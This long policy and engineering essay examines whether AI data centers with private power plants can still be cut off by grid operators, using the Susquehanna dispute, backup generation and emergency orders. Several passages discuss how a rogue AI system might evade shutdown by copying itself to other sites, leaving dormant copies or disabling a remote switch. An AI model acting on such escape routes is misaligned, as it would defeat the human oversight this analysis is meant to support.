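The Colossus 1 data center in Memphis made this approach famous. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought in mobile gas turbines in 2024 and had the first computers running within about four months. The site began off-grid but now has a grid connection, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). A utility can therefore cut off part of the site's supply, but the site also has large batteries and its own generators.

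Its successor, Colossus 2, depends more heavily on private power. In July, Occam Edge found 60 rented turbines there with a combined capacity of 1,445 MW. SpaceX was building a permanent 1,240 MW plant to replace them. The turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Occam Edge calls the permanent plant a "power island," but it is unclear whether the data center can also draw on the grid.

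The Socrates project in New Albany, Ohio, is a purer case. The energy company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants there for Meta, and Thomas reports that neither has a grid connection. In June, Thomas expected both to enter service by the end of September. Without a grid connection, there is no connection agreement through which a grid operator could give either plant orders. Unless the campus also has a separate grid supply, only Williams and Meta have breakers that would cut off its power.

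Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will be off-grid only temporarily. Its power plant, still unfinished in June, will have 813 small gas generators totaling 366 MW. For the first five years, they will serve only Meta and have no connection to the grid. After that, the local utility, El Paso Electric, will probably ask for approval to connect the plant to its transmission system.

Thomas found this pattern at several sites, which start on private power and connect to the grid later. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, has gas turbines running ahead of its full grid connection. If the pattern holds, many data centers will lack a public breaker for only a few years, but that would still worry anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within those years. Fully off-grid campuses are also planned in Utah and West Virginia. Their developers have ordered a total of about 6 GW of gas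 engines, but neither campus was running in June.

### Why an automatic relay is not an off switch

A possible objection to this view is that co-located data centers, including the one at Susquehanna, already have equipment that cuts them off automatically. In this equipment, a relay monitors electrical conditions and signals a breaker to open when something goes wrong.

But the relay protects the grid when the plant fails. It does nothing while the plant runs normally, whatever the computers are doing. The Susquehanna contract did not give PJM or PPL a command to open the breaker on demand. PJM's indirect route is to order the reactor to shut down, but an off-grid plant takes no orders from PJM.

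Off-grid sites have automatic protection too, mainly for their generators. AI training can make a data center's power use jump or fall very quickly, and generators handle this much less well than the grid. Occam Edge cites a study by Vertiv, a maker of data center power equipment, in which changes in load had to stay near 1% per second. If the load changed faster, the generators' protection would wrongly treat the change as a fault and disconnect the load. That could black out the servers without anyone's consent, but the site's owner chooses the settings, and an outsider has no reliable way to trigger the protection.

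Losing the plant may not stop the computers. When the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators, according to Axios.

But the relay weakens one version of the argument. If an automatic signal can open a breaker that carries a data center's whole supply from the plant, a signal from a public control room could probably open it too. The engineering would be minor compared with building the plant. It would be harder to give somebody outside the company the legal right to send the signal, and to keep everybody else from sending it. Attackers have already targeted the systems that shut down dangerous industrial processes. The EA Forum post mentions TRITON, malware designed to tamper with them. A remote off switch would need protection against hackers trying to cause a blackout and against an AI system trying to disable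 the switch.

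## The view that a data center beside a plant never leaves the grid

In the Susquehanna case, PJM's market monitor and the utility companies Exelon and AEP argued that Amazon's data center had not left the grid and couldn't. They were mainly arguing about who should pay for the grid, but if they were right about the engineering, sites like this one still depend on it physically. People who worry about losing a public off switch tend to assume that a data center with its own power plant has left the grid.

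The monitor said it was an "illusion" that a data center at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid, Utility Dive reported. Its evidence included the amended agreement. According to FERC's summary of the filings in its 2024 order, the monitor thought the new reliability terms made the remaining ties to the grid more obvious.

A nuclear plant needs outside electricity to operate, and Exelon and AEP said it cannot run disconnected from the grid, so a data center that depends on the plant also depends on the grid. They said the data center itself also uses ancillary services, which keep the grid stable. They argued that moving the meter changes the accounting but not the data center's physical reliance on the grid.

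PJM supported the Susquehanna amendment but agreed with much of this. At a September 2024 hearing before Maryland's utility regulators, it said that "under any configuration, co-located load is electrically connected and synchronized" to its system when consuming power, and therefore benefits from ancillary services. Three weeks earlier, PJM had told FERC that the amendment did not resolve whether the data center used those services. Exelon and AEP quoted the Maryland statement back to FERC. PJM was talking about data centers at grid-connected plants, whether or not the data centers had their own transmission service, so the statement doesn't apply to off-grid sites.

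### What the data center gets from the grid

Frequency control means constantly matching generation to demand. Suppose a reactor produces 1,260 MW and sends 300 MW to a data center. When a training run ends, the data center's demand falls to 200 MW. The reactor keeps producing 1,260 MW, the spare 100 MW flows onto the grid, and other plants reduce their output. If the reactor and data center were disconnected from the grid, the surplus would speed up the reactor's turbine, and the plant would have to get rid of the extra steam quickly or shut down. Weaver, a witness for Exelon and AEP, told FERC that nuclear plants typically don't adjust their output to follow demand, so other plants must do it for them.

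The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Report on Co-Location* (2024) considered a more extreme case, in which the whole data center suddenly stops drawing power. PJM might then have to order other generators to reduce their output and pay them for doing so, at other customers' expense.

Voltage support depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. When a short circuit on a nearby line pulls the voltage down, generators and other equipment in the area supply reactive power to bring it back up. Without enough reactive power, the voltage would stay low and the data center's protection systems might switch the servers to backup power. Weaver said Susquehanna could not supply enough reactive power by itself.

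Reserves are generating capacity that PJM keeps ready in case something fails. Some of it, called spinning reserve, comes from generators that are already running and can quickly produce more. If a large gas plant in Ohio breaks down, reserves replace its output within minutes. Without them, the frequency would fall across the whole grid, and the reactor beside the data center might disconnect to protect itself. Weaver complained that the amendment did not explain how Susquehanna would provide reserves for the data center.

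The last service, black start, restarts the grid after a widespread blackout. Most large power plants need outside power to start their pumps and controls, so grid operators pay a few plants that can start without it to start first and energize the lines to the others. Susquehanna is not one of them, according to Weaver. After a regional blackout, its reactors would need outside power to restart, and the data center would have to run on backup generation until they did.

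### The plant owners' reply

Constellation, Vistra and the Talen subsidiary that runs Susquehanna replied that the data center took nothing from the grid. Constellation said a relay could switch off the data center whenever the generator supplying it failed, leaving it with only its own backup generation. A nuclear plant could therefore stay synchronized with the grid, as it must, and still supply a separate customer. Talen cited the isolation breaker at Susquehanna.

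The owners and the monitor meant different things by "isolated." The owners meant that no grid power would reach the data center if the reactor stopped. A relay can ensure this if it works, but in *Overview of Large Co-Located Load Issues*, PJM's statement to a FERC conference, Bresler (2024) warned of reliability problems if "intended breakers do not open." The monitor meant that the data center would not need the grid at all. A relay can't achieve that, because the breaker is closed while the reactor is running, and the grid stabilizes both the reactor and the data center.

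Constellation had a better answer, which was that the generator, if anybody, used ancillary services, and would use them with or without a data center next door. FERC had previously decided not to charge generators for these services. Constellation's argument works fairly well for black start, since a reactor needs help restarting no matter who buys its power, but less well for frequency control, because sudden changes in a data center's demand give other plants extra balancing to do. Bresler thought it seemed appropriate for the data center to pay a share, because the generator could not serve it unless the grid stayed reliable, but left it to FERC to decide which of the two was using the services and should pay for them.

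Supporters of co-location in Maryland later conceded that such a data center might rely somewhat on ancillary and black start services through the plant's connection, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission, but said that these were a small part of wholesale costs. By spring 2025, the plant owner Constellation was willing to accept charges for these services to end the debate, and Vistra, another owner, acknowledged that some charges might be reasonable. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) then found that synchronized co-located loads do use frequency regulation and black start, and required PJM to create new services under which those loads would pay for both.

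So the monitor was right that a data center at a synchronized plant depends on the grid. But FERC distinguished data centers that use only these two services from those that also draw energy from the grid, which it said were taking transmission service as well.

Constellation and Vistra also argued that FERC had no authority over the sale of power to the data center. They said the power neither came from the interstate transmission system nor entered it, so state law governed the sale. Talen warned that the opposing argument would eventually bring every piece of electric equipment in the country under federal control.

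According to Bresler, however, Constellation argued in Maryland that state law did not support regulation of such private sales by the state commission either. The two arguments are compatible because Susquehanna is in Pennsylvania, which has different laws. If both succeeded, some of these sales could escape most regulation. The monitor considered this the main benefit of the arrangement for the data center. Maryland's commission asked the legislature to confirm that co-located loads are retail customers. That matters for control as well as cost, because a regulator with authority over the sale might be able to set conditions for interrupting it.

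### The $140 million estimate

To reach their estimate of the costs shifted onto other customers, Exelon and AEP's witnesses assumed that the data center would draw 480 MW at a 98% load factor, meaning that its average demand would be 98% of its maximum. That comes to about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year:

480 MW × 0.98 × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.12 million MWh

They then priced this consumption at LP-5, a PPL retail rate for large users, and included transmission, distribution, various PPL surcharges, some PJM services and taxes. The total works out to about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

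Talen did not dispute that PPL would collect roughly this much from an ordinary customer of that size, but it denied that anyone else would have to pay it. PPL had built nothing to deliver power to the data center, so it had no construction costs to pass on to other customers. At most, Talen said, PPL would miss out on revenue. PPL also thought the witnesses, who had used its rate, had overstated the effect on its customers.

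Exelon and AEP replied that all customers share the cost of the existing grid, so the others pay more if one is exempt. Who is right depends largely on what the data center would have done otherwise. Other customers lost its contribution to the cost of lines they already shared if it would have become an ordinary PPL customer, but they lost nothing if it would have gone to another region.

PPL later forecast that the campus would lower other customers' transmission charges once it joined the grid, which suggests that the lost contribution was real. But $140 million is probably too high an estimate, because it includes taxes and distribution charges, and a data center beside a power plant may not use the distribution system. It also covers all 480 MW, although Talen already had permission for 300 MW. At the same rate, the 180 MW that FERC was considering would account for about $53 million.

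Talen's answer also left out some later costs. Maryland's commission described how a co-located load could use up most of the spare capacity on a power line without overloading it. The next customer to connect would then trigger an expensive upgrade, and the data center might pay nothing toward it.

The monitor also worried about market prices. It estimated that dedicating all of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant to a co-located load would have cost Maryland $546 million in PJM's latest capacity auction, in which PJM buys commitments to supply future power. However, it expected similar price effects from a load of the same size that connected in the ordinary way. Those costs are a reason to build more power plants as data centers grow, wherever the data centers connect.

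### Why dependence is not a switch

A government that wanted to use this dependence to stop an AI system could have the transmission owner open the interconnection breaker, separating both the plant and the data center from the grid. If Exelon and AEP are right that a nuclear plant can't run islanded, the reactors would shut down and the data center would lose its normal supply.

This approach would cut off the data center by disabling the power plant beside it. Disconnecting both Susquehanna reactors to cut off a 300 MW data center could deprive other customers of up to 2,220 MW. PJM might be able to spare that much on a mild night, but losing it on a hot afternoon could cause the kind of shortage that load shedding is meant to fix. Even then, the servers could keep running on backup generation.

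PJM also can't withhold most ancillary services from one data center. Every user on a synchronized grid shares the same frequency, so PJM can't let it drift for Amazon while holding it steady for a nearby hospital. Reserves also protect everyone at once. Exelon and AEP could therefore complain about free riding, since a data center that refuses to pay for frequency control still gets it.

A switch that cut off only the data center would leave the reactors running and the rest of the region supplied. The isolation breaker that Talen described is much closer to this than anything on the monitor's list. The plant owners, who argued that the data center was independent of the grid, thus also described equipment that could cut off the data center alone. But neither PJM nor PPL can open the breaker on demand.

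PJM would also have to go through the plant's owner. Bresler suggested that FERC consider whether having the generator as the main point of contact was good enough.

Political pressure might also help keep the power on. Bresler imagined a generator failing while it supplied AI computing that some people considered important for national security. PJM would have no duty to supply the data center from the grid and might be unable to do so safely, but officials might press it to try. Those officials would presumably be reluctant to cut off a working data center because of an uncertain warning about its AI.

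The monitor's argument is strongest for nuclear plants. During the Susquehanna case, Exelon and AEP said that a plant and data center that really didn't use the grid should disconnect from it and run on their own, and they were confident that a nuclear plant couldn't do this. Many gas plants can adjust their output quickly, and some can start without outside power, so a data center beside one may need the grid much less.

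FERC's 2025 order made that challenge something like a rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), a plant in PJM must disconnect from the grid and run fully islanded if it wants to supply a co-located load without naming a customer to take transmission service for that load. Owners of nuclear plants will almost certainly accept the charges for transmission service. Some owners of gas plants might prefer to disconnect, which would settle the argument about payment but also end the grid operator's physical control over the site.

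## The view that cutting grid power would not stop the computing

A skeptic can argue that a grid operator's control over the power supply was never much use for stopping an AI system. Large data centers have their own backup generation, and a leading AI system runs at many sites. If cutting off an ordinary grid-supplied data center would not stop the AI in it, it hardly matters that a private power plant makes the power harder to cut. This argument disputes an assumption shared by people who fear losing a public off switch and people who say a data center can't really leave the grid, which is that the grid operator's control is worth having.

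Few people seem to make the whole argument. Power engineers worried about the grid provide most of the evidence about backup power, while the point about many sites comes from people writing about AI, who seldom mention power plants.

### From the breaker to the fuel tank

If a transmission owner opens the service breaker that feeds a data center, the servers can keep running on backup power for as long as the generators' fuel lasts. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) switch the servers to batteries almost instantly. The servers need the batteries because diesel generators take at least a few seconds to start, and servers crash after a much shorter loss of power. Once the generators are running steadily, they feed the UPSs.

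NERC's *Incident Review* describes several versions of this equipment. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid and investigates large disturbances.) Some buildings have UPSs of 2 to 5 MW that each protect a whole section, and others have a small UPS in every rack. Another design stores energy in a spinning flywheel instead of batteries, and a clutch connects a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down.

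Batteries typically last only minutes, and after that a data center can run only as long as its generators have fuel. Many operators keep roughly a day or two of diesel on site, but the amount varies and few publish their figures. The off-grid data center in Virginia that lost its gas turbines in July 2026 ran on diesel for 24 hours. With regular fuel deliveries, a site could run for much longer.

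The largest AI campuses would find those deliveries hard to sustain. A big diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour it produces, so a 300 MW data center would need:

300 MW × 70 gallons per MWh = 21,000 gallons per hour

A road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons. The site would need two or three of them every hour, day and night.

Some AI sites may also have less backup than an ordinary data center. A company that hosts banks and hospitals can't let its servers stop, but a company training a model can save its progress and restart later, so it has less reason to buy enough generators to back up every chip. At a campus without full backup, cutting grid power might stop most of the computing within minutes. It is unclear how common such campuses are.

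### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Data centers in Northern Virginia have disconnected from the grid several times without being told to. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Breakers at both ends opened to isolate the fault, then closed again automatically in case it had cleared. The fault was still there, so the voltage in the area dropped sharply each time they closed. NERC counted six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

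About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. NERC found that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power, and that utility equipment had disconnected none of them. Most of the loss came from controls that count voltage dips. After three dips within about a minute, they move the site to backup and keep it there until somebody switches it back by hand. Around 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

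A much larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure took another line out of service. According to PJM, data centers drawing nearly 3,000 MW switched to backup first. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect from the grid. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event it had experienced. *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) puts the total data center load on PJM's system at about 11,000 MW, so roughly a third of it moved to backup in one morning.

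NERC's review covers the electrical side of the 2024 event and doesn't establish whether programs kept running. The best account of the computing comes from Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia wrote that a facility keeps computing through such a transfer without losing a transaction, and that this happened at thousands of pieces of equipment on July 22. Savalia gave no logs from particular data centers, and Amazon benefits from looking reliable. But UPSs are designed to keep computers running during a transfer, and customers would probably have noticed if a third of the region's data centers had stopped working.

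These events are strong evidence that backup power usually starts when needed, but weaker evidence about a deliberate cutoff, because the grid soon recovered and how long the fuel would last wasn't tested. They also show that a utility can't confirm a shutdown from its own meters, since demand disappeared from the grid while the servers kept running.

Regulators want to prevent such sudden transfers. FERC has ordered NERC to write reliability standards for data centers. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November. PJM expects NERC's requirements for data centers to stay connected through brief dips to come in 2027. Those requirements would make accidental transfers rarer, but data centers would still have their generators if somebody cut the power on purpose.

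### The 2026 emergency orders

In January 2026 the US Energy Department began giving grid operators permission to move data centers onto backup power. It relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Under this section, an energy secretary who finds that there is an emergency, such as one caused by a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, can require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" would best meet the emergency. Past secretaries had mostly used the section to let power plants exceed their pollution limits.

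The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), signed on July 3, let PJM call on customers' generators and batteries only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of energy emergency. At that level, operators expect to cut off ordinary customers. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, defense sites, water treatment and similar needs. PJM had to report any use within a day, and the order expired after four days.

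That order extended an earlier one that PJM had requested in June. *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026) defined large loads as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at each connection point. Bryson, who heads PJM's operations, also asked the department to make clear that utilities could help bring backup online, "including by disconnecting large loads" from utility power. The July 3 order allows PJM to call on the utilities as needed, but it doesn't expressly mention disconnection.

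Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), issued during a January storm, PJM instructs the transmission owners, which pass the instruction to the retail utilities, which then contact each data center through its usual account representative. That may work in a heat wave that forecasters saw coming, but it looks too slow and too mild to stop a hostile AI system.

The department wrote that conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use the authority, and PJM warned large users to be ready to switch to backup within 15 minutes. Later that month, Hoplamazian reported in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that neither PJM nor the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana, had moved any data center to backup. The Southwest Power Pool had not done so even though it declared the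 highest alert level on July 20, according to an order from the Department of Energy (2026). By mid-October the department had given PJM this authority nine times that year, and Souder confirmed that PJM had never used it.

The Section 202(c) orders had no effect on anyone's computing, and the servers should have kept running even if PJM had used the orders. Standing curtailment rules and Texas's disconnection law also exist to relieve the grid. Section 202(c) would be poorly suited to stopping an AI system on a healthy grid. The July order cites "other causes" of emergency besides shortages, which leaves some room for argument, but the powers it quotes are for supplying electricity, not withholding it.

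In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation was still unused nationwide. That is about 14 times the capacity of the Susquehanna plant, though the estimate is not limited to data centers.

### One system at many sites

Even if a data center had no backup power, cutting its grid supply would not necessarily stop an AI system, because the system could run elsewhere. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and any data center with a copy and enough suitable chips can run it. This is what Axios meant by there being no single plug to pull. If PJM somehow cut off every data center in its region, and their backup power too, the computing that Anthropic rents at the Colossus sites near Memphis would be unaffected.

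The objection is stronger for a model in use than for one in training. Companies run copies of a finished model in many data centers to serve millions of people, and each copy can work without the others. A training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so companies tend to concentrate it on one campus or a few. Cutting the power there would stop the run. But the company could later resume it elsewhere from saved progress, and so could a misaligned system that had gained access to the files and to other computers.

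Utilities would also have to be told which sites to cut off, and early in a cyberattack by AI agents, nobody may know. *Infinite Potential*, from the nonprofit policy research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

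### What researchers on AI emergencies propose

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a rogue system that has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe, a situation in which local disconnection would already have failed. Vermeer weighs three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. None is sure to work, and all could do great collateral damage. Vermeer chose options with global reach, and so did not test whether cutting off one data center early would help. If anything, the drawbacks of the global options are a reason to act before a system spreads.

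Acting early is difficult too. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found that industry's safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Waiting a day for a diesel tank to run dry would not meet their recommendation that containment measures be rapid and flexible.

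*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a hostile system into three classes of severity. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular targets. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the system access to computing. The most severe class, in which governments accept catastrophic damage to prevent an existential disaster, includes shutting down power infrastructure.

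But cutting power to one data center seems closer to denying the system computing than to blacking out a region, since few people outside the company and its customers would lose anything. Officials would probably be more willing to do it than to shut off power to a city.

Gruetzemacher also warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions ease, so a power cut would have to last until somebody had dealt with those copies. He expects a simpler remedy for accidental loss of control, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, could interrupt the process, and it might not resume once the agents were disconnected from one another. Even a brief stop could be enough, but only if it stopped the computers themselves and didn't just cut the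 grid supply.

### Why a partial shutdown may still be worth having

The skeptic is right that opening a service breaker would rarely stop a leading AI system at once, but Gruetzemacher argues that containment only has to end a system's ability to operate freely, not eradicate it. If a system depended on a few very large campuses, losing one could slow it down or interrupt its training even if copies survived elsewhere. Gruetzemacher also expects credible containment measures to somewhat deter a system from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding.

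A delayed shutdown can also be useful. Once grid power is cut, the data center can run only until its fuel runs out, unless outsiders deliver more. Meanwhile, its staff can investigate and halt the programs, and officials can look for copies at other sites. If the alarm turns out to be false, officials can restore grid power before the fuel runs out, and the interruption may cost the business very little. An official who would hesitate to stop a billion-dollar business on an uncertain warning might therefore be willing to cut its grid power.

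The delay has a serious drawback if the system really is hostile. Its servers still have power, and usually a network connection, so it could have hours to copy itself elsewhere. Anyone cutting the grid supply to stop it should probably cut the data center's network lines first, or at least at the same time. If the system can act within minutes, cutting the grid supply alone could make things worse by warning it.

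Co-location also matters more than the skeptic allows because it affects how long the fuel lasts. An ordinary data center that loses the grid may need fuel deliveries for its backup generators within a day or two. A gas plant beside a data center gets its fuel through a pipeline, and a nuclear reactor usually runs for well over a year between refuelings. The difference may be small in the first few hours, when the servers keep running either way. But if the plant can operate without the grid, cutting the grid connection doesn't limit how long the data center can run.

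## Whether plant and data center can run without the grid

When someone disconnects a power plant from the grid, the data center beside it loses its main power supply only if the plant shuts down. A large US reactor almost certainly would shut down, but a gas plant built for a data center may keep running.

### Why a reactor needs power from outside

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The heat starts at about 6% of the full-power level and falls to about 0.5% after a day, which is still around 20 MW for a reactor of Susquehanna's size. Pumps have to remove this heat, but the plant is no longer generating the electricity to run them.

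The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires two power systems for safety equipment, one on the site and one off it (*Station Blackout*, 1988). The off-site supply is called the "preferred power system," and NRC reviewers look for at least two physically independent circuits. Diesel generators at the plant are the fallback. Under a standard operating license, a plant that loses all its outside circuits has about a day to restore one before it must start shutting down.

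The circuits that power a reactor's safety systems can be separate from the line that carries its output. At a plant wired this way, a transmission owner could cut off the output while leaving the safety systems powered, and anyone planning a disconnection should insist on that.

Some reactors can keep running when disconnected from the grid, powering only their own pumps and controls. Engineers call this house load operation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009), most European reactors and about half of Japan's could do this, but no US plant used the capability. The generator's output has to drop from full power to about 5% without the reactor shutting down. That requires a large condenser, valves that let steam bypass the turbine, and controls that coordinate the reactor and turbine. The designers of the Palo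 Verde plant in Arizona tried to enable its reactors to keep running after a complete loss of load, but this never worked because the abrupt change in the core triggered the protection system.

When the grid failed in the blackout of August 14, 2003, nine US reactors shut down automatically within three minutes, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Loss of the Electric Power Grid* (2003). Diesel generators and other on-site sources ran the essential safety systems. The next morning, there was still no schedule for restarting any of the reactors. By that afternoon, six of the nine had outside power again, and one had never lost it.

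### When a 1,260 MW reactor loses its outlet

Suppose one Susquehanna reactor is producing 1,260 MW. It is sending 480 MW, the amount in the rejected amendment, to the data center and the other 780 MW to the grid when the grid connection is cut.

The steam is still driving the turbine at full power, but 62% of the electrical load has gone, so the turbine speeds up. If the turbine and generator hold about five seconds' worth of full output as spinning energy, a plausible figure for a machine this size, the frequency initially rises at this rate:

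60 Hz × (780 MW ÷ 1,260 MW) ÷ (2 × 5 seconds) ≈ 3.7 Hz per second

Turbine protection typically acts at about 110% of normal speed, or 66 Hz. The turbine would reach that speed in less than two seconds, so its control valves have to close almost immediately.

That leaves the reactor producing more steam than the turbine can use. Bypass valves can send some of it straight to the condenser, but many US plants can divert only about a quarter of full steam flow this way, far less than the surplus in this example. Susquehanna's reactors are boiling-water reactors. When the turbine valves close suddenly in this type of reactor, the pressure rises and collapses steam bubbles in the core, which raises the reactor's power. The protection system is designed to shut the reactor down before that does any damage.

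According to the Nautilus Institute (2015), nuclear plants can keep running after losing some load, but in a more serious disturbance they shut down the reactor, separate from the grid, and rely on batteries and emergency generators. An instant loss of 780 MW is probably large enough to cause such a shutdown.

The data center would therefore lose its main supply within seconds, and its batteries and generators would have to take over. They might take over even before the reactor shut down, because the frequency and voltage would be swinging and data center controls quickly switch to batteries in response. That switch would also remove the other 480 MW of the reactor's load.

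A few US plants can avoid a full shutdown by cutting the reactor to 40–50% power and sending the steam to the condenser. But according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they then run their own equipment on outside power until the main generator is reconnected. The data center would still get no power from the plant during that time.

An operator might instead reduce the reactor's output over several hours until it met only the needs of the data center and the plant, and then disconnect from the grid. The reactor would lose little load at that moment, but it would then have to match the data center's demand by itself. Even in Belgium, where reactors help control the grid's frequency, they do so by varying their output between 97.5% and 100% of rated power. An AI training run can change a data center's demand by far more than that within seconds. Exelon and AEP were almost certainly right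 that this plant can't run as an island with its data center, at least not without major changes to its equipment and license.

Everyone else on the grid loses the 780 MW, which over a day is 18,720 MWh, worth about $940,000 at a wholesale price of $50 per MWh, and other plants have to replace it. The grid can usually absorb the loss. When a reactor tripped in Texas, probably at the South Texas Project, demand was low and other generation was already rising for the morning, according to Grid Status' *How the ERCOT Market Responds to a Nuclear Trip*. If reserves were short, the same loss could force grid operators to cut power to some customers. The sudden loss of a nuclear unit can also disturb the outside power supply that the plant itself relies on, according to the IAEA's *Reliability and resilience of electrical grid for and with nuclear power plant*.

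A grid operator could stop the data center's main supply this way, but this would be crude. With a few hours to spare, it would be better to order a normal reactor shutdown, which would give the region time to start other plants.

### The outage of November 2023

Shutting down the reactor cuts off the data center's main supply only if no power reaches the servers by another path. At Susquehanna, the automatic equipment meant to block power from other paths has already failed once.

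In November 2023 one of the two reactors had an unplanned outage. Talen's subsidiary had intended the data center to draw on the other reactor, but the data center drew power from the grid for several hours, as the subsidiary later acknowledged to FERC. Exelon and AEP had already suspected this because no load seemed to have dropped when the reactor went offline. Since early that year, the interconnection agreement had required protection to prevent the data center from drawing grid power.

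PPL explained that the wires that carry a reactor's output to the grid can also carry power the other way. If the reactor stops and no breaker or switch opens, current can flow from PPL's lines through the idle plant's equipment to the data center. A large load that PPL and PJM couldn't previously see would then appear on the grid without notice.

Talen's subsidiary paid PPL for the service it had used, then changed the wiring and added equipment. Now, if the plant's generation fails, redundant signals should open the isolation breaker. Exelon and AEP objected to relying on such a scheme permanently, saying that grid companies generally use automatic schemes like this until they can build something sturdier.

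Redundant signals help if a sensor breaks or a cable is cut, but not if the breaker itself sticks. Duplicate equipment can also fail together. At the Forsmark plant in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard caused a voltage surge that disabled two of four redundant backup power systems, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The agency's report recommended that plants study what happens when a grid fault coincides with a stuck breaker or failed protection.

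The failure left the servers running, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use automatic separation as an off switch. Nobody at the data center would have noticed anything wrong. It is unclear why the power draw lasted for hours, but an operator trying to stop a dangerous system would need somebody to check the breaker and the current through it, and would need a second breaker ready to open.

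### How a gas plant runs alone

A gas plant has no decay heat to remove, and it can burn less fuel when demand falls. But some gas plants have protection that stops the generators when the plant disconnects from the grid, so a developer who wants the site to keep running without the grid has to design for that.

Whether the site can run without the grid depends mostly on the size of the plant relative to the data center. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compares several ways to supply a 1,000 MW data center. With 250 MW of local generation, the site normally imports the other 750 MW. If it loses its grid connection, the data center has to cut its load by 750 MW almost at once, or the overloaded generators will shut down too. With 1,200 MW of local generation, the plant can carry the whole load, and losing the connection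 may not affect the data center at all.

Developers often use many small generators. Three 400 MW turbines could supply an 800 MW data center even if one failed, but the owner would have to pay for 400 MW of spare capacity. Smaller machines provide more protection for less money, because each failure removes little power. At Stargate Frontier, an OpenAI campus in Texas, the gas plant's permit allows 620 engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Thomas. Losing one would reduce the plant's capacity by less than 0.2%.

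Small units also help if the plant was exporting power when it was disconnected from the grid. Modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated output, so switching some off is better than running all of them at a low level.

Without the grid, the plant has to provide its own inertia, the spinning mass that slows any change in frequency, and its own fault current, the surge that lets breakers detect a short circuit. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, but batteries and fuel cells only about 1.2 to 2 times. A site running only on batteries and fuel cells might be unable to clear its own short circuits.

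Batteries are much better at smoothing the load. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the computers' demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore down the turbine shafts, so xAI installed the first part of a 150 MW battery system. Batteries can also carry the load while another generator starts. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centers, said in July 2026 that its clients' batteries averaged half the capacity of their gas plants.

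### The turbines at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a popular example of a data center that could do without the grid. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* reported that OpenAI had ordered 29 gas turbines of 34 MW each for it:

29 × 34 MW = 986 MW

Such a plant could lose five turbines and still have 816 MW, enough for an 800 MW load. Losing a sixth would leave it 18 MW short. Developers call one spare unit "N+1," so this plant would be N+5.

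How often six or more turbines would be out depends heavily on each one's reliability. If each is available 95% of the time and failures are independent, at least six of the 29 would be out about 0.3% of the time, or roughly 25 hours a year. At 90%, the figure the investor Peter Perri gave for a single plant, there would be a shortage about 6% of the time, or 23 days a year. Operators can reduce shortages by spreading out maintenance, but a broken gas pipeline or a faulty control system can make them more common by stopping all the turbines at once.

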